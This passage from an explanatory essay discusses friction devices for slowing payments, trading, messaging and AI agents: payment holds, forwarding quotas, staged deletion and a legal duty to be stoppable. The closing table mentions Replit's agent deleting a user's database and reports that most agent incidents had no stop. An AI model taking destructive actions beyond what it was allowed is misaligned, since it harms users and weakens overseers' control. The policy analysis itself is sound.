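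Suppose two banks each have $8 million a year in fraud losses that a payment hold would prevent. Each bank bears $2 million of its losses, and its customers bear the rest. If only one bank introduces the hold, it saves $2 million but loses $5 million in business as impatient customers leave, so it is $3 million worse off. If both introduce it, customers have no reason to leave, and each bank is $2 million better off. Both banks would therefore do better under a rule requiring the hold than if they were left to compete.

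But the law could instead make banks repay their customers' losses in full. A bank that introduced the hold alone would then save $8 million and lose $5 million, so it would have reason to go first. Britain's repayment rule gives banks some of this incentive. It also leaves them free to find ways to prevent fraud with less delay, which a rule prescribing a hold would not.

Some companies have added friction without a law requiring it. IEX used its cable to attract investors who felt that other exchanges treated them unfairly, and Ohm and Frankle think a physical box makes a good brand symbol. But IEX still handles only a small share of American trading, and its rival NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. WhatsApp limited forwarding under threat of a lawsuit. Both companies had an advantage that many agent developers lack, because IEX's delay protected its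 own customers and WhatsApp's users could not easily take all their contacts to another service.

Competition discourages developers from making agents wait more than it discourages them from making actions reversible. Customers rarely object to being able to recover their files, but many users of coding agents already switch off approval prompts.

Frischmann and the human rights scholar Susan Benesch argue for regulation in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023). The main legal obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. But American courts allow reasonable rules about when, where and how people speak, such as a ban on megaphones at night, if the rules apply regardless of what people say. Frischmann and Benesch argue that a delay before posting, or a limit on forwarding, could qualify if it applied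 to every message. Courts would still examine such a rule, but less strictly than one aimed at particular opinions.

A content-neutral limit on forwarding slows prayers and public health advice as much as rumours, and WhatsApp acknowledges that much of what people forward is helpful. The legal question is easier for many agents, since a limit on how many records they may delete has little to do with speech.

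Developers can also agree to coordinate their pace. Perez reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed coordinated checkpoints for developing more capable AI, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that the proposal concerns how fast companies develop new models and does not settle who can stop an agent that is already running. Developers can also easily break such promises when a rival seems to be getting ahead, and competitors who agree to make their products slower may get into trouble with competition law.

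The table matches the devices to the functions that friction used to serve.

| Device | Function it restores | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Time to stop | IEX's delay defeats some fast trading strategies by design | People who can wait lose nothing |
| Computational postage | Limiting targets | Laurie and Clayton's calculation counts against it for email | Spammers use hijacked computers, while honest senders pay in full |
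| Refundable deposit | Rationing review | Worked example only | People with little money stay away |
| Quota | Limiting targets, rationing review | WhatsApp reports 25% less forwarding and 70% fewer highly forwarded messages | Extra accounts and altered apps |
| Identity binding | Limiting targets, by making quotas harder to dodge | Proposal by Chan and colleagues | Stolen or borrowed identities |
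| Trading halt | Time to reconsider, time to stop | Futures recovered after a five-second pause in 2010, but China's rule backfired in 2016 | People rush to act before the halt |
| Payment hold | Time to reconsider, a chance of refusal | In use in Britain, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes | Some victims realise too late, and honest payments wait too |
| Staged deletion and rollback | More time to stop, because the damage is not yet final | Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent had deleted | Cannot recall a leak or a sent message |
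| Limit on changes | Time to stop | Arithmetic only | Many agents share the work, or one change does all the damage |
| Legal duty to be stoppable | Time to stop, a chance of refusal | Perez found no stop in about 80% of reported incidents | Nobody presses the button, or a stop hits everyone |
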